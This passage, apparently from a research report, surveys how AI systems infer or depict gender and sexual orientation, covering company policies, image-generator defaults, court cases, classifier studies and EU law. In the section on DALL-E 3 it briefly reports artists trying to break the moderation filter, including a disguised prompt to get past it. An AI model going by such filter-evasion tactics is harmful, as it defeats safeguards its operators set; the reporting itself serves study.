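Besides training models to refuse, companies write rules for their customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit classifying people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. They give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example but don't list those attributes. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using the company's models to sort people by their biometric data to work out any trait on a fixed list, which includes race, religion, union membership and "sex life or sexual orientation".

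Gender identity is not on that list. The same list appears in OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*, a help page about European law, so both companies most likely took the wording from the law. The omission is therefore poor evidence of what either company thinks about guessing gender.

Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* has gone further by adding a ban on inferring "sensitive attributes such as gender, race, nationality, religion, or specific age". This wording could prohibit even labeling a person in a photograph "male" or "female". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) begins with a general ban on breaking the law, which would cover inferring sexual orientation wherever the law forbids it.

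Rules about biometric data fit the classifier experiments better than they fit chatbots. A guess based on a wedding photograph or a flag doesn't measure the body, so a ban on biometric sorting might not cover it. OpenAI's policy is broader because it mentions social behaviour and personal traits, and it separately forbids profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorization.

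It is even less clear whether a ban on inference covers the edits in Datta and colleagues' study, because making an invented face "look gay" infers nothing about anyone. If the photograph showed a real person, OpenAI's rule against using someone's likeness without consent could apply, but only if the result might pass as authentic.

### What image generators treat as normal

A model can also leave gay people out of a picture when the request doesn't mention orientation. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 for five weeks, and discussed the results with them in workshops. One artist entered the prompt "intimacy" 24 times. DALL-E 3's moderation system blocked five attempts, and none of the other 19 produced a same-sex couple.

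Nineteen pictures are too few to establish a rate. If one picture in ten showed a same-sex couple, a run of 19 without one would still happen about 14% of the time:

$$0.9^{19} \approx 0.14$$

The result could come from a model that rarely draws same-sex couples or from one that never does. The artist described the experience as the "dull trauma of never actually seeing ourselves represented". Having to add words to a prompt to get such a couple is a burden in either case.

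When the artists added words to their prompts, the results were narrow in another way. One made six pictures with the prompt "a queer person" and found that everyone looked about 22, thin and rich, and that all but one wore rainbow clothes or pins. Another made 18 with the same prompt and saw mostly masculine people and many rainbows. When an artist asked GPT-4 for queer poetry, it wrote lines about "hidden love", and the artist had to tell it to leave out the shame.

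The moderation system accounts for some of the gaps. It blocked 401 of the group's 2,092 attempts to make pictures. Taylor and colleagues used logistic regression to find the 40 words most closely linked to a block, which included "lgbtqia", "multigender", "erotic" and "female". "Male" and "safe" were among those most closely linked to acceptance.

The same list of blocked words includes "banana", "milk" and "robot", so a word can score highly because of the other words in its prompts. Many of the artists were trying to break the system, and 74% of the attempts used a prompt that the group entered more than once. One artist, hoping to get past the filter, asked for two loaves of bread in the style of Tom of Finland, a cartoonist known for homoerotic drawings. The researchers present the word list only as support for what the artists reported, and it can't support much more than that. The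 tests date from February 2024, and DALL-E 3 is now an old system.

The artists' complaints therefore have two causes. A company that filters out "erotic" has decided what its customers may make. But if a generator draws only men with women for "intimacy", it may be reproducing the pictures and captions it was trained on, without anyone having chosen that result.

### Partners, pronouns and faceless workers

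*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a study of text rather than pictures, found a similar default in a newer model, Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Without a supplied opening, Claude's stories about a nurse were about a woman in a relationship with a man, and Claude nearly always named her Sarah. The researchers then gave Claude a few opening words to continue. "His partner" produced more same-sex couples, although the phrase doesn't specify the partner's gender. The word "partner" can't fully explain this, since "her partner" changed almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the model associates male nurses with same-sex relationships.

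Claude treated "their" in the opening "their partner" as a plural and went back to the heterosexual default, though the phrase might have led to a nurse who uses "they".

An equivalent test with photographs would show models same-sex and different-sex couples in matching poses and count how often they describe each pair as a "couple" or as "friends". None of the studies described here did this. Suitable pictures may be hard to find. *CaughtCheating* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can spot signs of infidelity in couples' social media photographs, consists overwhelmingly of cisgender, heterosexual couples. *CaughtCheating* attributes this to a shortage of labelled pictures of anyone else.

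The evidence is better on how models assign gender when a picture shows none. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, used generated pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations. A human annotator discarded any picture with a visible sign of gender. When asked to describe what the worker was doing, three of the four models almost always wrote "the person" or otherwise avoided gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes assigned a gender, and called 80% of the delivery drivers male.

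The researchers then asked the models to guess "male or female" in one word.

| Occupation | Women among US workers | "Male" guesses, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |

Make-up artists were the only workers that every model labelled female. If the models had followed occupational stereotypes, they would have labelled the hairdressers and babysitters female too, so they seem to have a male default that often overrides those stereotypes. One model guessed "male" for the florist even though its reasoning included the statement that flower shops are typically associated with women. However, an image generator drew the workers and may have given them broad shoulders or other male proportions that the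 annotator didn't notice.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined the numbers inside the models. For each small patch of a picture, they found the 20 closest entries in a list of gendered words, such as "father" and "wife", and calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. A patch with 15 female words and 5 male ones nearby scores 0.5. For some occupations, including babysitter, the scores leaned female while the answer was "male". Female associations were strongest in the middle to later layers of the network and weakened before the output, while male ones grew stronger throughout.

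The forced question had no option for a non-binary worker or for "cannot tell". Another study, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, gave both options to an earlier model, InternVL2-8B, which almost never chose "nonbinary". The free descriptions of the faceless workers did better without any new label, because "the person is arranging flowers" is correct whatever the worker's gender.

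## Interviews, documented cases and analyses of harm

Audits and experiments record what software outputs but seldom what happens to the people it labels, so there is much less evidence about the effects on them. Australian courts have examined one case closely, and transgender Uber drivers have described several others to reporters. Beyond those cases, there are mostly fears and arguments about what could happen.

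### One selfie, judged by software and then by a person

Giggle was a social media app for women, founded by Sall Grover. To join, a person gave a phone number and uploaded a selfie. Software from Kairos then estimated whether the face was female or male. Kairos's gender classifier was one of the eight in the 2019 audit.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2024) describes how Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, uploaded a selfie in February 2021 and the software let her in. Months later, probably in September, Grover looked at the selfie, thought it showed a man and blocked the account. Grover said that she, her mother and a friend took turns reviewing the pictures the software had accepted, but the judge thought Grover had done nearly all the reviewing herself. Between 50 and 5,000 people were trying to join each day, so a backlog probably explains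 the delay.

The harm to Tickle therefore came from the person checking the software's results. But the fact that the app let her in is weak evidence that the software recognised her as a woman, because Grover had chosen a lenient setting. She told the court that she had picked a stated accuracy of 94% because it turned away fewer women with poor selfies while still keeping out most men. That figure sounds more like a threshold for the "female" score than a level of accuracy. If Grover's setting put the threshold below 0.5, the app would have admitted some people whose "male" score was higher than their "female" score.

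Tickle told the court that the software had determined she was a woman. The judge accepted that she had passed the filter and treated the rest of her statement as an account of what passing meant to her.

Tickle sued under Australia's Sex Discrimination Act. In August 2024 the judge awarded her A$10,000 for indirect discrimination, because Giggle required users to look like cisgender women (women whose gender matches the sex registered at their birth). He rejected her claim of direct discrimination because the evidence did not prove that Grover knew Tickle was transgender when blocking her.

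In May 2026, three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed on that point, ruling in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* that direct discrimination does not require such knowledge. They found it sufficient that Grover and her company had shut Tickle out, and then refused to readmit her, because of her "gender-related appearance". The judges doubled the award to A$20,000, including A$8,000 for aggravating conduct.

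On 10 September 2026 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, so the May ruling stands. The Catholic Herald's *High court rejects Sall Grover’s appeal in transgender discrimination case* quotes the court as saying the appeal had "insufficient prospects of success". Grover had argued that sex is binary and cannot change, and that a women-only app addressed disadvantages women face online. The appeal judges stressed that they were interpreting the Act, not deciding whether it is a good law.

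The courts ruled on Grover's decision, not on the software's classification. Their reasoning still matters for gender classifiers, which also sort people by appearance without any information about their identity. If the software had rejected Tickle, Giggle probably could not have defended itself on the ground that nobody knew she was transgender, but the judges did not have to decide that question.

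Tickle had found few people to connect with on the app and had lost interest before Grover blocked her, so losing the service was a minor harm. The more serious harm was being told, in effect, that she was not a woman, and it would have been no less serious coming from a machine.

### Drivers locked out by a selfie check

Uber's software does a different job from Giggle's, although in both cases a transgender person submits a selfie and loses access. Uber introduced its Real-Time ID Check to confirm that the driver is the person it had screened. The check matches a face to an identity, which doesn't require a gender label.

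Typical matching software accepts a driver's new selfie if its cosine similarity to the stored photograph is high enough. Hormones, a beard or a new haircut can lower the similarity so much that the software wrongly treats the driver as somebody else, even if it has measured the difference between the pictures correctly.

CNBC's *Some transgender drivers are being kicked off Uber's app* (2018) reported that drivers across the United States had their accounts suspended, some permanently, after selfie checks. One was Janey Webb, who began transitioning around the time she started driving for Uber in October 2017 and whose appearance had since changed considerably. Metro Weekly, which also covered her case, reported that Microsoft's face recognition software compared each selfie with the driver's licence photograph, and that Uber suspended the account while it investigated any mismatch.

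An up-to-date reference photograph would probably help a driver in Webb's position, but adding "non-binary" to a label vocabulary or removing "male" and "female" from it would not.

A second group of complaints came in 2021, and software's role in them is less clear. The Los Angeles Times (2021) reported that Adrian Escobedo, a transgender man, was locked out after lunch on his first day delivering for Uber Eats. He resubmitted his documents at least 20 times before working out that his old licence photograph didn't match his current pictures, in which he had a moustache and goatee. Writing for the ACLU of Southern California, a civil liberties group, Escobedo says that he had earned $80 that morning and that Uber Eats didn't explain why it rejected his documents. The problem was with document approval, and an employee comparing the two photographs could have made the same decision as a program.

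Five transgender drivers had come forward, according to The Advocate's *Uber Reportedly Blocked Trans Drivers’ Accounts For Being “Fraudulent”* (2021). Uber called this a "regrettable customer experience" and promised to reactivate the accounts, according to Xtra Magazine's *Uber is still discriminating against trans drivers*. Three California cities questioned the company, and the City of San Francisco published a statement asking whether these were isolated mistakes or part of a pattern.

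Individual stories are good evidence that transgender drivers were locked out by Uber's identity check and lost work, but not of how often this happened. Measuring that would require Uber's records of how many transgender drivers took the check and how many failed, along with the same figures for everyone else. The comparison matters because cisgender drivers' appearances also change, for example when they grow beards.

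Old records can cause problems for transgender people even without face software. In September 2026 a tribunal in New South Wales ordered a health department to pay A$35,000 for indirect gender identity discrimination over a name check. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026) argues that the decision was wrong.

### What transgender people expected from gender classifiers

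In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, an interview study by Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham published in April 2018, one man foresaw something like the Uber lockouts. People often accuse transgender people of "catfishing", or luring others with a false online identity, and he worried that software would mistake them for fraudsters too. Both cases involve a suspicion of fraud, although he was talking about gender classifiers and the drivers' lockouts came from comparisons with old photographs.

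The researchers interviewed 13 transgender people by phone, usually for more than an hour. Seven described themselves as non-binary, genderqueer or bigender, and three worked in technology. The researchers asked for reactions to possible uses of gender classifiers in marketing, security and robots, so the participants were imagining how a machine's label would affect them rather than recalling it.

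All 13 participants had serious concerns about the software, and none could think of a benefit to the people it classified. Some feared that it would out them, and that they could lose a job or be attacked as a result. Others worried that companies would store and sell the data. One participant pictured detectors at toilet doors that classified people by their faces, and another pictured a government using the software with a registry to keep transgender people out of public jobs.

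One participant gave a real example, an advertising screen that had crashed and revealed a program for guessing the age and gender of passers-by. In *Gender is personal*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) describe what is probably the same screen, in a Norwegian pizzeria, which showed women advertisements for salad and men advertisements for meat. Seeing the wrong advertisement does little harm, but the customers had no idea that a camera was classifying them, and they might never have found out if the software hadn't crashed.

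Hamidi and colleagues also asked how being misgendered by a machine would compare with being misgendered by a person:

| Compared with a person's mistake | Participants | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 7 | It adds to what people already do; a person can be corrected; a computer seems objective |
| The same | 3 | Machines are subjective too, and people design them |
| Better | 3 | The machine is simply "stupid"; nothing is meant by it |

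The researchers conclude that many people would find a machine's mistake more harmful than a person's. But the majority was slim, at seven of 13 participants, and the paper lists one participant both among those who thought a machine's mistake would be better and among those who thought a computer's apparent objectivity made it worse. The participants were also recruited through Facebook groups, professional contacts and community centres, so the count from such a small group is weak evidence about transgender people in general.

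The participants' reasons are more useful than the number who held each view. People differ on whether a computer seems objective, and one participant said a mistake would mainly tell her about the assumptions in the design. Whatever a customer feels about being misgendered, they can't correct a hidden camera, whereas a shop assistant who says "sir" can apologise.

Some participants did not rule out a good version of the technology. One of the technologists thought that inclusive technology could be "empowering" and, because technology is everywhere, make transgender people seem more ordinary. Another participant had some hope for the distant future, but none for the politics of the time. Tickle's evidence also clearly shows that she attached meaning to having passed Giggle's filter.

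Some people would be more likely than others to get a label they welcome. One participant pointed out that a two-value system favours transgender people who look conventionally male or female. Such a system has no label that someone who is neither a man nor a woman would welcome. Three participants, described in the study as non-binary, said that strangers never got their gender right, so a binary classifier would only misgender them again. Five of the 13 participants rejected the idea that gender can be read from appearance at all, and one of those five said that adding categories wouldn't solve the problem.

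### Harm to a group and harm to a person

Interviews can record how a person expects to feel. Katzman and colleagues are more concerned with representational harm, which lowers a whole group's standing through how a system depicts, names or omits it. They distinguish four kinds, and treat a fifth problem, denying people the ability to self-identify, as a harm to individuals. The definitions below follow *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022), and the examples are based on those of Katzman and colleagues.

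| Harm | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Presenting a link between looks and a social group as natural | A tagger assigns gender by the length of a person's hair |
| Stereotyping | Repeating an oversimplified belief that supports a social hierarchy | A tagger labels women on snowboards as men |
| Demeaning | Treating a group as less deserving of respect | A tagger misgenders people |
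| Erasing | Failing to recognise a group or things associated with it | A tagger has no word for non-binary people |
| Denying self-identification | Putting people in a category without their consent | A classifier assigns a gender to someone who never agreed to it |

Wang and colleagues count the last row as a representational harm like the others. Katzman and colleagues separate it from them, which is more helpful because it explains how a correct label can wrong someone. If a hidden camera labels a woman "female", the label is correct, but it was assigned without asking her.

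The closest example for sexual orientation is Tumblr's ban on adult content, which also removed posts from queer communities. Katzman and colleagues class this as erasure. They also describe a picture of women marching for the vote that an image tagger labels only "people", "walking" and "street". These tags would also be accurate for a Pride march, but they would miss the point of the picture. "Pride march" would be a better tag because it describes the event, which banners and flags can show, without guessing each marcher's orientation.

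Katzman and colleagues' categories make it easier to say what is wrong with an output, but they don't show that the output has changed anyone's beliefs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these harms are theoretical constructs that nobody can measure directly. A count of missing or insulting tags describes the software's output, and it is an inference that this output lowers a group's standing. Researchers could test part of this inference by giving people photo collections with different tags and comparing their attitudes afterwards.

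### When a label exposes someone

Katzman and colleagues also warn that labels can make people more visible, and so more vulnerable to violence, surveillance and job loss. Taggers are a particular concern because people read the tags, which help users search their own photographs and serve as descriptions for people who can't see the pictures.

Suppose a bisexual man has not told his family about his boyfriend, and a photo app labels their holiday pictures "gay couple". The label is strictly wrong about him because he is bisexual, but a relative who searches the shared album will still learn about the relationship, and a more accurate app would expose him more reliably.

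If a screen at work displays "male" beside a transgender woman whose colleagues don't know that she is transgender, it misgenders her and may also out her. This counts as one error in an accuracy table, the same as labelling a long-haired cisgender man "female", although that mistake will usually do no more than embarrass him.

These harms are predicted, and the interviews and court rulings don't include anyone who lost a job or suffered violence because an image tagger revealed something about them.

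### Use by governments

The danger would be greatest where being gay can lead to prison. More than 60 countries still criminalize consensual sex between adults of the same sex, and several of them allow the death penalty for it. Many governments also hold passport or identity-card photographs of most adults.

None of the studies and cases discussed so far documents an authority using software to infer anyone's sexual orientation from a face. Kosinski and Wang wrote that governments already had such tools, but owning face recognition software isn't evidence of using it to look for gay people. The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because the advertising screen at the Norwegian pizzeria was discovered by accident, and a secret police force has more reason to hide what its cameras do.

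Police also need such software less than people sometimes assume in public debate. They can get names and messages from a seized phone, a dating app or an informer, and these are more useful in court than a classifier's score. A face classifier would be more useful for deciding whose phone to seize than as evidence.

A wrong label could do serious harm. In the worked example based on Wang and Kosinski's results, about seven of every eight men flagged were straight. If the police question such a man, search his phone or ask his employer about him, his family and neighbours may learn of the suspicion, and he can't prove that he isn't attracted to men. Some of Hamidi and colleagues' participants felt that a computer's judgement of their gender would seem more definitive than a stranger's, and the police could likewise put too much trust in a score for sexual orientation.

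Having a person check each flag might not help much. At Giggle, the human reviewer relied on her own impression of a face, which is no better founded than the software's classification. A reviewer who looked for other evidence, such as private messages, might clear some straight men but would also identify more of the gay men.

One participant imagined software guarding a toilet door, which would be a gender classifier whose decisions the state enforces. Giggle already had a private version, using a camera and a two-value classifier to decide who could enter a women's space. Such a gate would also stop women whom nobody meant to exclude. The four classifiers in the 2019 audit were right for an average of 98.3% of the portraits under #woman. At that rate, a gate that checked 10,000 women a day would turn away about 170, and the audit's pictures were clearer than most images from a camera above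 a door would be.

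## Whether to add labels, remove them or ask the person

A company whose gender classifier has no correct label for non-binary people can add one, stop labelling gender, or ask people their gender. Researchers have tried adding a label, Google and Microsoft have removed gender words from some products, and Quaresmini and Zanotti have proposed software that lets people correct the gender it assigns them. Companies have fewer options for sexual orientation, because EU law bans most systems that infer it from a person's face or body.

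### Classifiers with a "non-binary" class

To train the three-class classifier in *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*, the researchers collected about 2,000 pictures of 67 public figures from Wikipedia's list of people with non-binary gender identities. The group included genderfluid, genderqueer and agender people, but the researchers put all 67 in one class. They then adapted existing neural networks to output three labels and combined the scores of three of these networks.

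| Classifier | Men | Women | Non-binary people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 87.9% | 85.8% | 0% | 51.7% |
| Three labels | 90.0% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 90.4% |

Most of the overall improvement comes from having the missing label at all. Non-binary people appear in 510 of the 1,260 test pictures, so getting 92% of those right adds

$$\frac{510}{1260} \times 92.0 \approx 37.2$$

percentage points, out of a total gain of 38.7.

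The classifier may have reached 92% by recognising 67 familiar faces, in which case the figure doesn't show that it could label a stranger. There are about 30 pictures per person, and the researchers don't say whether they kept the people in the test pictures out of the training pictures. About half the pictures went into training. If the researchers split them at random, then for any test picture, the chance that none of the same person's 29 other pictures went into training is $0.5^{29}$, less than one in 500 million.

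In *GINN* (2023), Berta, Vacchetti and Cerquitelli avoided this problem by training on 55 of the same 67 people and testing on the other 12. They added 4,000 pictures of men and women from the CelebA collection of celebrity portraits. Their best model labelled 94.4% of the test pictures correctly. They also report F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's pictures that a model labels correctly with how often that label is correct when the model uses it. The score for non-binary people was 0.99 out of 1, higher than for men (0.92) or women (0.93).

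Non-binary people have no common look, so the model's better results for them are more likely to come from how the pictures were gathered than from their being easier to recognise than men or women. Their pictures came from one collection and the men's and women's from another, so the model could learn to tell the collections apart. Gathering all the pictures in the same way would test this explanation. Leuner's replication, which used three dating sites, had the same weakness. Berta and colleagues warn against relying on a test with only 12 non-binary people and doubt that the model is ready for real use.

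Berta and colleagues used LIME, a method that hides parts of a picture and measures how the prediction changes, to find out which parts of a face the model used. For non-binary people, the eyes and lips stood out, and the researchers suspect that make-up was the cue. The choice of people may explain this, since the examples printed in the 2020 paper are Adore Delano, Aja and Courtney Act, all well-known drag performers. In the 2020 experiment, however, heavy make-up made mistakes more likely, so the two classifiers may have used make-up differently.

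At best, a classifier with a "non-binary" class learns to detect a look that some openly non-binary celebrities share. The 2020 paper acknowledges that some non-binary people keep their identity private and that some change how they present to suit the setting. The classifier would probably label these people "male" or "female", and it might label a woman with an androgynous haircut "non-binary".

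The second mistake would be common because non-binary people are a small share of the population. Suppose that 1% of people are non-binary, and that a classifier identifies 92% of them but also labels 5% of everyone else non-binary. Among 1,000 people, it would label about 9 non-binary people correctly and about 50 other people wrongly. The 5% is an assumption, since the 2020 classifier was wrong about 10% of the men and 11% of the women, but the published results don't show how many of those errors were "non-binary" labels.

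The researchers' fairness measure doesn't test whether a picture can reveal someone's gender. They divided the classifier's lowest accuracy for any class by its highest, and treated a ratio below 80% as a sign of unfair impact. One version of the classifier scored 89.71/91.11, or 98.5%, so it did about equally well on all three classes in the test pictures.

According to Biometric Update's *Research to improve facial biometrics-based gender classification LGBTQ inclusivity criticized*, Os Keyes argued that defining people's gender without their consent cannot be trans-inclusive, and doubted that the researchers had consulted anyone from the groups concerned. Better training pictures wouldn't resolve the objection about consent.

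*Gender in Pixels*, Beretta's review of 65 computer vision papers that acknowledge genders beyond the usual two, also opposes predicting gender from appearance. One of Beretta's concerns is that security software might treat people who depart from gender norms as a threat. A two-label classifier misgenders non-binary people without singling them out, but one with a "non-binary" label could be used to find people who look non-binary, whatever its developers intended.

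Adding "nonbinary" to the answer options for a vision-language model takes far less work than collecting portraits, but it may change little. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, InternVL2-8B hardly ever produced that answer.

### Products that dropped gender words

Removing gender labels is more reliable than adding one, because a product can't misgender anyone with a label it doesn't return. According to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, Google removed gender labels from its tagger on 19 February 2020, citing a company principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Google has since upgraded the tagger, most recently in 2024, and the notes don't mention the labels returning.

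Google gave up less by removing gender labels than a competitor would have, because it had never offered a gender classifier. Scheuerman, who had led the 2019 audit, welcomed the decision but told VentureBeat (*Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*) that he thought Google was trying to set itself apart from its competitors. Google may have had that motive as well as its stated one.

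The release notes give "man" and "woman" as examples but don't list every word that Google removed. Removing "woman" also leaves words such as "hairstyle" in place. "Hairstyle" doesn't name a gender, but Google's tagger had returned it mostly for the women in the portraits of members of Congress.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced a broader withdrawal in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Its Face service would stop estimating gender, age, emotional state, smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up. New customers lost these features on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Google's reason was that appearance doesn't reveal gender, whereas Microsoft put more weight on misuse, such as stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. That may be why Microsoft also withdrew estimates of hair and make-up, which are visible in a photograph.

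Microsoft's withdrawal applied to its Face service, with an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes pictures and surroundings to blind people. According to Microsoft's documentation, a separate captioning service still uses "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" by default, but customers can have the software replace these words with "person".

| Product | Gender words |
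|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision tagger | "Person" instead of "man" or "woman" since 2020 |
| Microsoft Face service | No gender estimate since 2023 |
| Microsoft image captions | Four gendered words by default, "person" as an option |
| Amazon Rekognition | Two gender labels, with a warning that they don't show identity |
| Clarifai | Two gender labels in tests published in 2025 |

Microsoft's *Generate image alt text with Image Analysis*, a guide to producing the text that screen readers read aloud, warns of "embarrassing errors", such as labelling a "male-identifying person" as a woman. It recommends the version with the gender-neutral option, which prevents these errors but also removes correct gender words.

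Keeping only the gender words with high confidence scores would be difficult with this service. The example caption "a man pointing at a screen" has one score, 0.49, for the whole sentence, so a customer can't tell whether the uncertainty is about the man, the pointing or the screen.

Some gender classifiers return a score for the gender label itself, so a customer could ignore any label that scores below a threshold, such as Amazon's recommended 99%. Rondina and colleagues found that Amazon's classifier labelled 66% of their pictures correctly with at least 99% confidence, and Clarifai's did so for 60%. A strict threshold therefore leaves many people without a label, and it may not help non-binary people. If a non-binary person looks conventionally feminine, the software can return "female" with a very high score.

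### What gets lost without gender words

Gender is sometimes the point of a picture. If software captions a photograph of a military academy's first women graduates "people in uniform", it leaves out the reason someone took the photograph. A sighted reader would probably notice that the graduates all appear to be women, but a blind reader who relies on the caption would not. The tags for the women's suffrage march in Katzman and colleagues' example have the same problem.

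A caption can sometimes avoid the choice between "woman" and "person" by describing what is visible, such as long hair, a beard or a wedding dress. This gives a blind reader much of the evidence a sighted reader has and lets them draw their own conclusion. But such descriptions are wordy, and they don't help when the people's gender is what matters. For the graduation picture, a caption writer who knows the occasion should write "women".

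Researchers also need some record of people's gender, even one based on appearance, to measure bias. Using the labels they added to LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues found that men appeared alongside crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the pictures would predict. Among captions with a positive or negative tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women.

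However, the record can come from outside the product under test. Schwemmer and colleagues already knew the gender of the members of Congress whose portraits they used, so they could have found the uneven use of "hairstyle" even if the taggers had returned no gendered words. A company can likewise remove gender words from its product and keep a separate set of test pictures of people who have stated their gender. Google's decision made it harder to check the tagger on pictures of strangers, but audits are still possible.

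Removing gender from a model's training data is harder than removing words from its output. Beretta calls removing it from the data the "blindness approach" and cites research showing that it often falls short, because signs of gender are spread through the background and content of pictures as well as people's appearance. In the tests with pasted backgrounds, for example, cropping out hair or make-up would have left the wedding-dress shop in the picture.

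### Letting the person correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti's 2025 proposal, Fairness through Feedback, copies how people correct one another. The user submits a picture of their face, and the software displays its guess. The user then has five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary". The software replaces its guess with the typed word, or keeps the guess if the user types nothing.

The software also keeps its guess if the user types a label that isn't on its list. If it guesses "woman" and the user enters "agender", it still classifies the user as a woman. Quaresmini and Zanotti point out that developers can extend the list, but accepting whatever the user types would solve the problem without one.

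The system's training data has only two genders, so at first it can't label anyone "non-binary". Its accuracy for non-binary people is therefore the share of them who type the word in time. The software treats silence as agreement, so someone who reads slowly, or who doesn't want to type "non-binary" in front of a colleague, gets the wrong label.

Users can choose to let developers retrain the software on their pictures and answers, which Quaresmini and Zanotti expect to raise its accuracy over time. But they also expect any fixed list of labels to become outdated, and sum up the two effects as

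$$U(t) \propto \frac{A(t)}{L(t)}$$

where $U$ is the system's usefulness at time $t$, $A$ is its accuracy and $L$ is how incomplete its list has become. Usefulness grows only if accuracy increases by a larger proportion than incompleteness does. They haven't tested this relationship, and it isn't obvious how anyone would measure $L$.

Quaresmini and Zanotti themselves ask why the software in this proposal should guess at all. They largely accept the objection, saying that they value fairness over efficiency. They also suggest that users' answers could help build more inclusive datasets. That is a weak reason to guess, because a form with an optional gender question could collect the same answers without misgendering anyone first. The guess saves a little typing for people it labels correctly, and classifiers already worked well for most of them.

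Correcting the software would add to the correcting that many non-binary and trans people already do. In a survey that Quaresmini and Zanotti cite, 59% of non-binary respondents said that people misgendered them every day, compared with 25% of trans men and women. Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that leaving the corrections to marginalised people may itself be unjust.

They would allow gender classifiers only where nobody gains or loses access to a service because of the label. This rules out using classifiers for Giggle's entry check, or for reserved parking and discounted tickets for women. It also removes most of the incentive to give a false answer. They would let an online clothes shop guess which section to open, provided that customers can correct the guess before the shop acts on it. A shop could also just show two or three links.

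Nobody can correct a label they don't know about. Quaresmini and Zanotti expect their method to be practical mainly in phone apps, where the user is also the person in the picture. It could not have helped the customers in front of the Norwegian pizzeria's advertising screen or the people in LAION-400M.

### Self-description in captions and datasets

Asking works better for captions on pictures people post of themselves. Someone who posts a self-portrait can write the alt text, and a screen reader will read it aloud. One person might write "me, a non-binary person, in a dark suit" and another might prefer "me in a dark suit". Captioning software could draft the part about the suit and leave any mention of gender to the person posting.

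In many cases, nobody can ask the people in a picture how they identify. A news photograph may show a crowd, and a friend who posts a group picture may not know how everyone in it identifies, or may know but have no right to say. A caption can use public information about a named person, or describe only what is visible. Software shouldn't automatically copy a person's self-description from one setting to another, because someone may be openly non-binary among friends online but not at work.

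Researchers can ask the people in their datasets for their gender. Beretta counts ten of 65 papers under self-reported gender and four under informed consent. Beretta also notes that such datasets cost a lot and often contain pictures much tidier than everyday ones, so a model that does well on them might still do badly on blurred holiday photographs. But they are the only datasets in which the gender label records what people say about themselves rather than what someone else saw.

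### What EU law forbids

Adding labels makes less sense for sexual orientation than for gender. A classifier with "bisexual" as well as "gay" and "straight" would have a correct label for more people, but it could also expose more of them. The ImageNet team deleted its orientation categories, and chatbots usually refuse to guess. European Union law now forbids many such guesses.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that categorise individual people by their biometric data, such as measurements of the face, to infer their sex life or sexual orientation. The ban also covers inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, and religious or philosophical beliefs. A company that sells or uses such a system risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the ban applies to trying to infer these things,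 a company probably couldn't defend its "gay" and "straight" labels by showing that they are often wrong.

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the Act's bans that month. One of their examples of a prohibited system is close to Wang and Kosinski's experiment: software that analyses the faces in social media users' photographs, sorts the users by assumed sexual orientation and shows them advertisements on that basis.

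The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so developers can check whether a dataset represents different groups. It also allows some categorising of biometric data in law enforcement, although the example in the Act's preamble is sorting pictures by hair or eye colour, which is very different from sorting suspects by orientation. The Act as a whole excludes systems built solely for scientific research and those used exclusively for national security. A university could therefore repeat the dating-site experiment without breaking this ban, though data protection law would still apply.

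The list includes neither gender identity nor sex. The drafters can't have overlooked gender classifiers, because the preamble names sex as a category that biometric systems might use. A shop camera that labels customers "male" or "female" therefore falls outside this ban, even though it misgenders some of them.

The ban also doesn't cover guesses based on a partner or a rainbow flag, because these aren't biometric data, but data protection law can cover them. A Lithuanian law required certain officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that these names were sensitive data, because a reader could work out someone's sexual orientation from them.

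The case was about names on a website, but its reasoning also fits a photo service that tags two men "gay couple", and probably one that stores "husband" beside a man's picture of another man. A company can legally hold such sensitive data only if it has one of a short list of justifications, such as the person's explicit consent. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so it would also cover a bisexual man whom the software had labelled gay. The list of sensitive data again omits gender identity.

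Article 50 of the AI Act may be the most useful rule for people whom a camera classifies without their knowledge. Under the Act's original timetable, from August 2026 anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system must tell the people exposed to it, except in some criminal investigations. Customers would have learned about the camera from a notice beside the pizzeria's screen, but they still wouldn't have known which label they got or had a way to change it.
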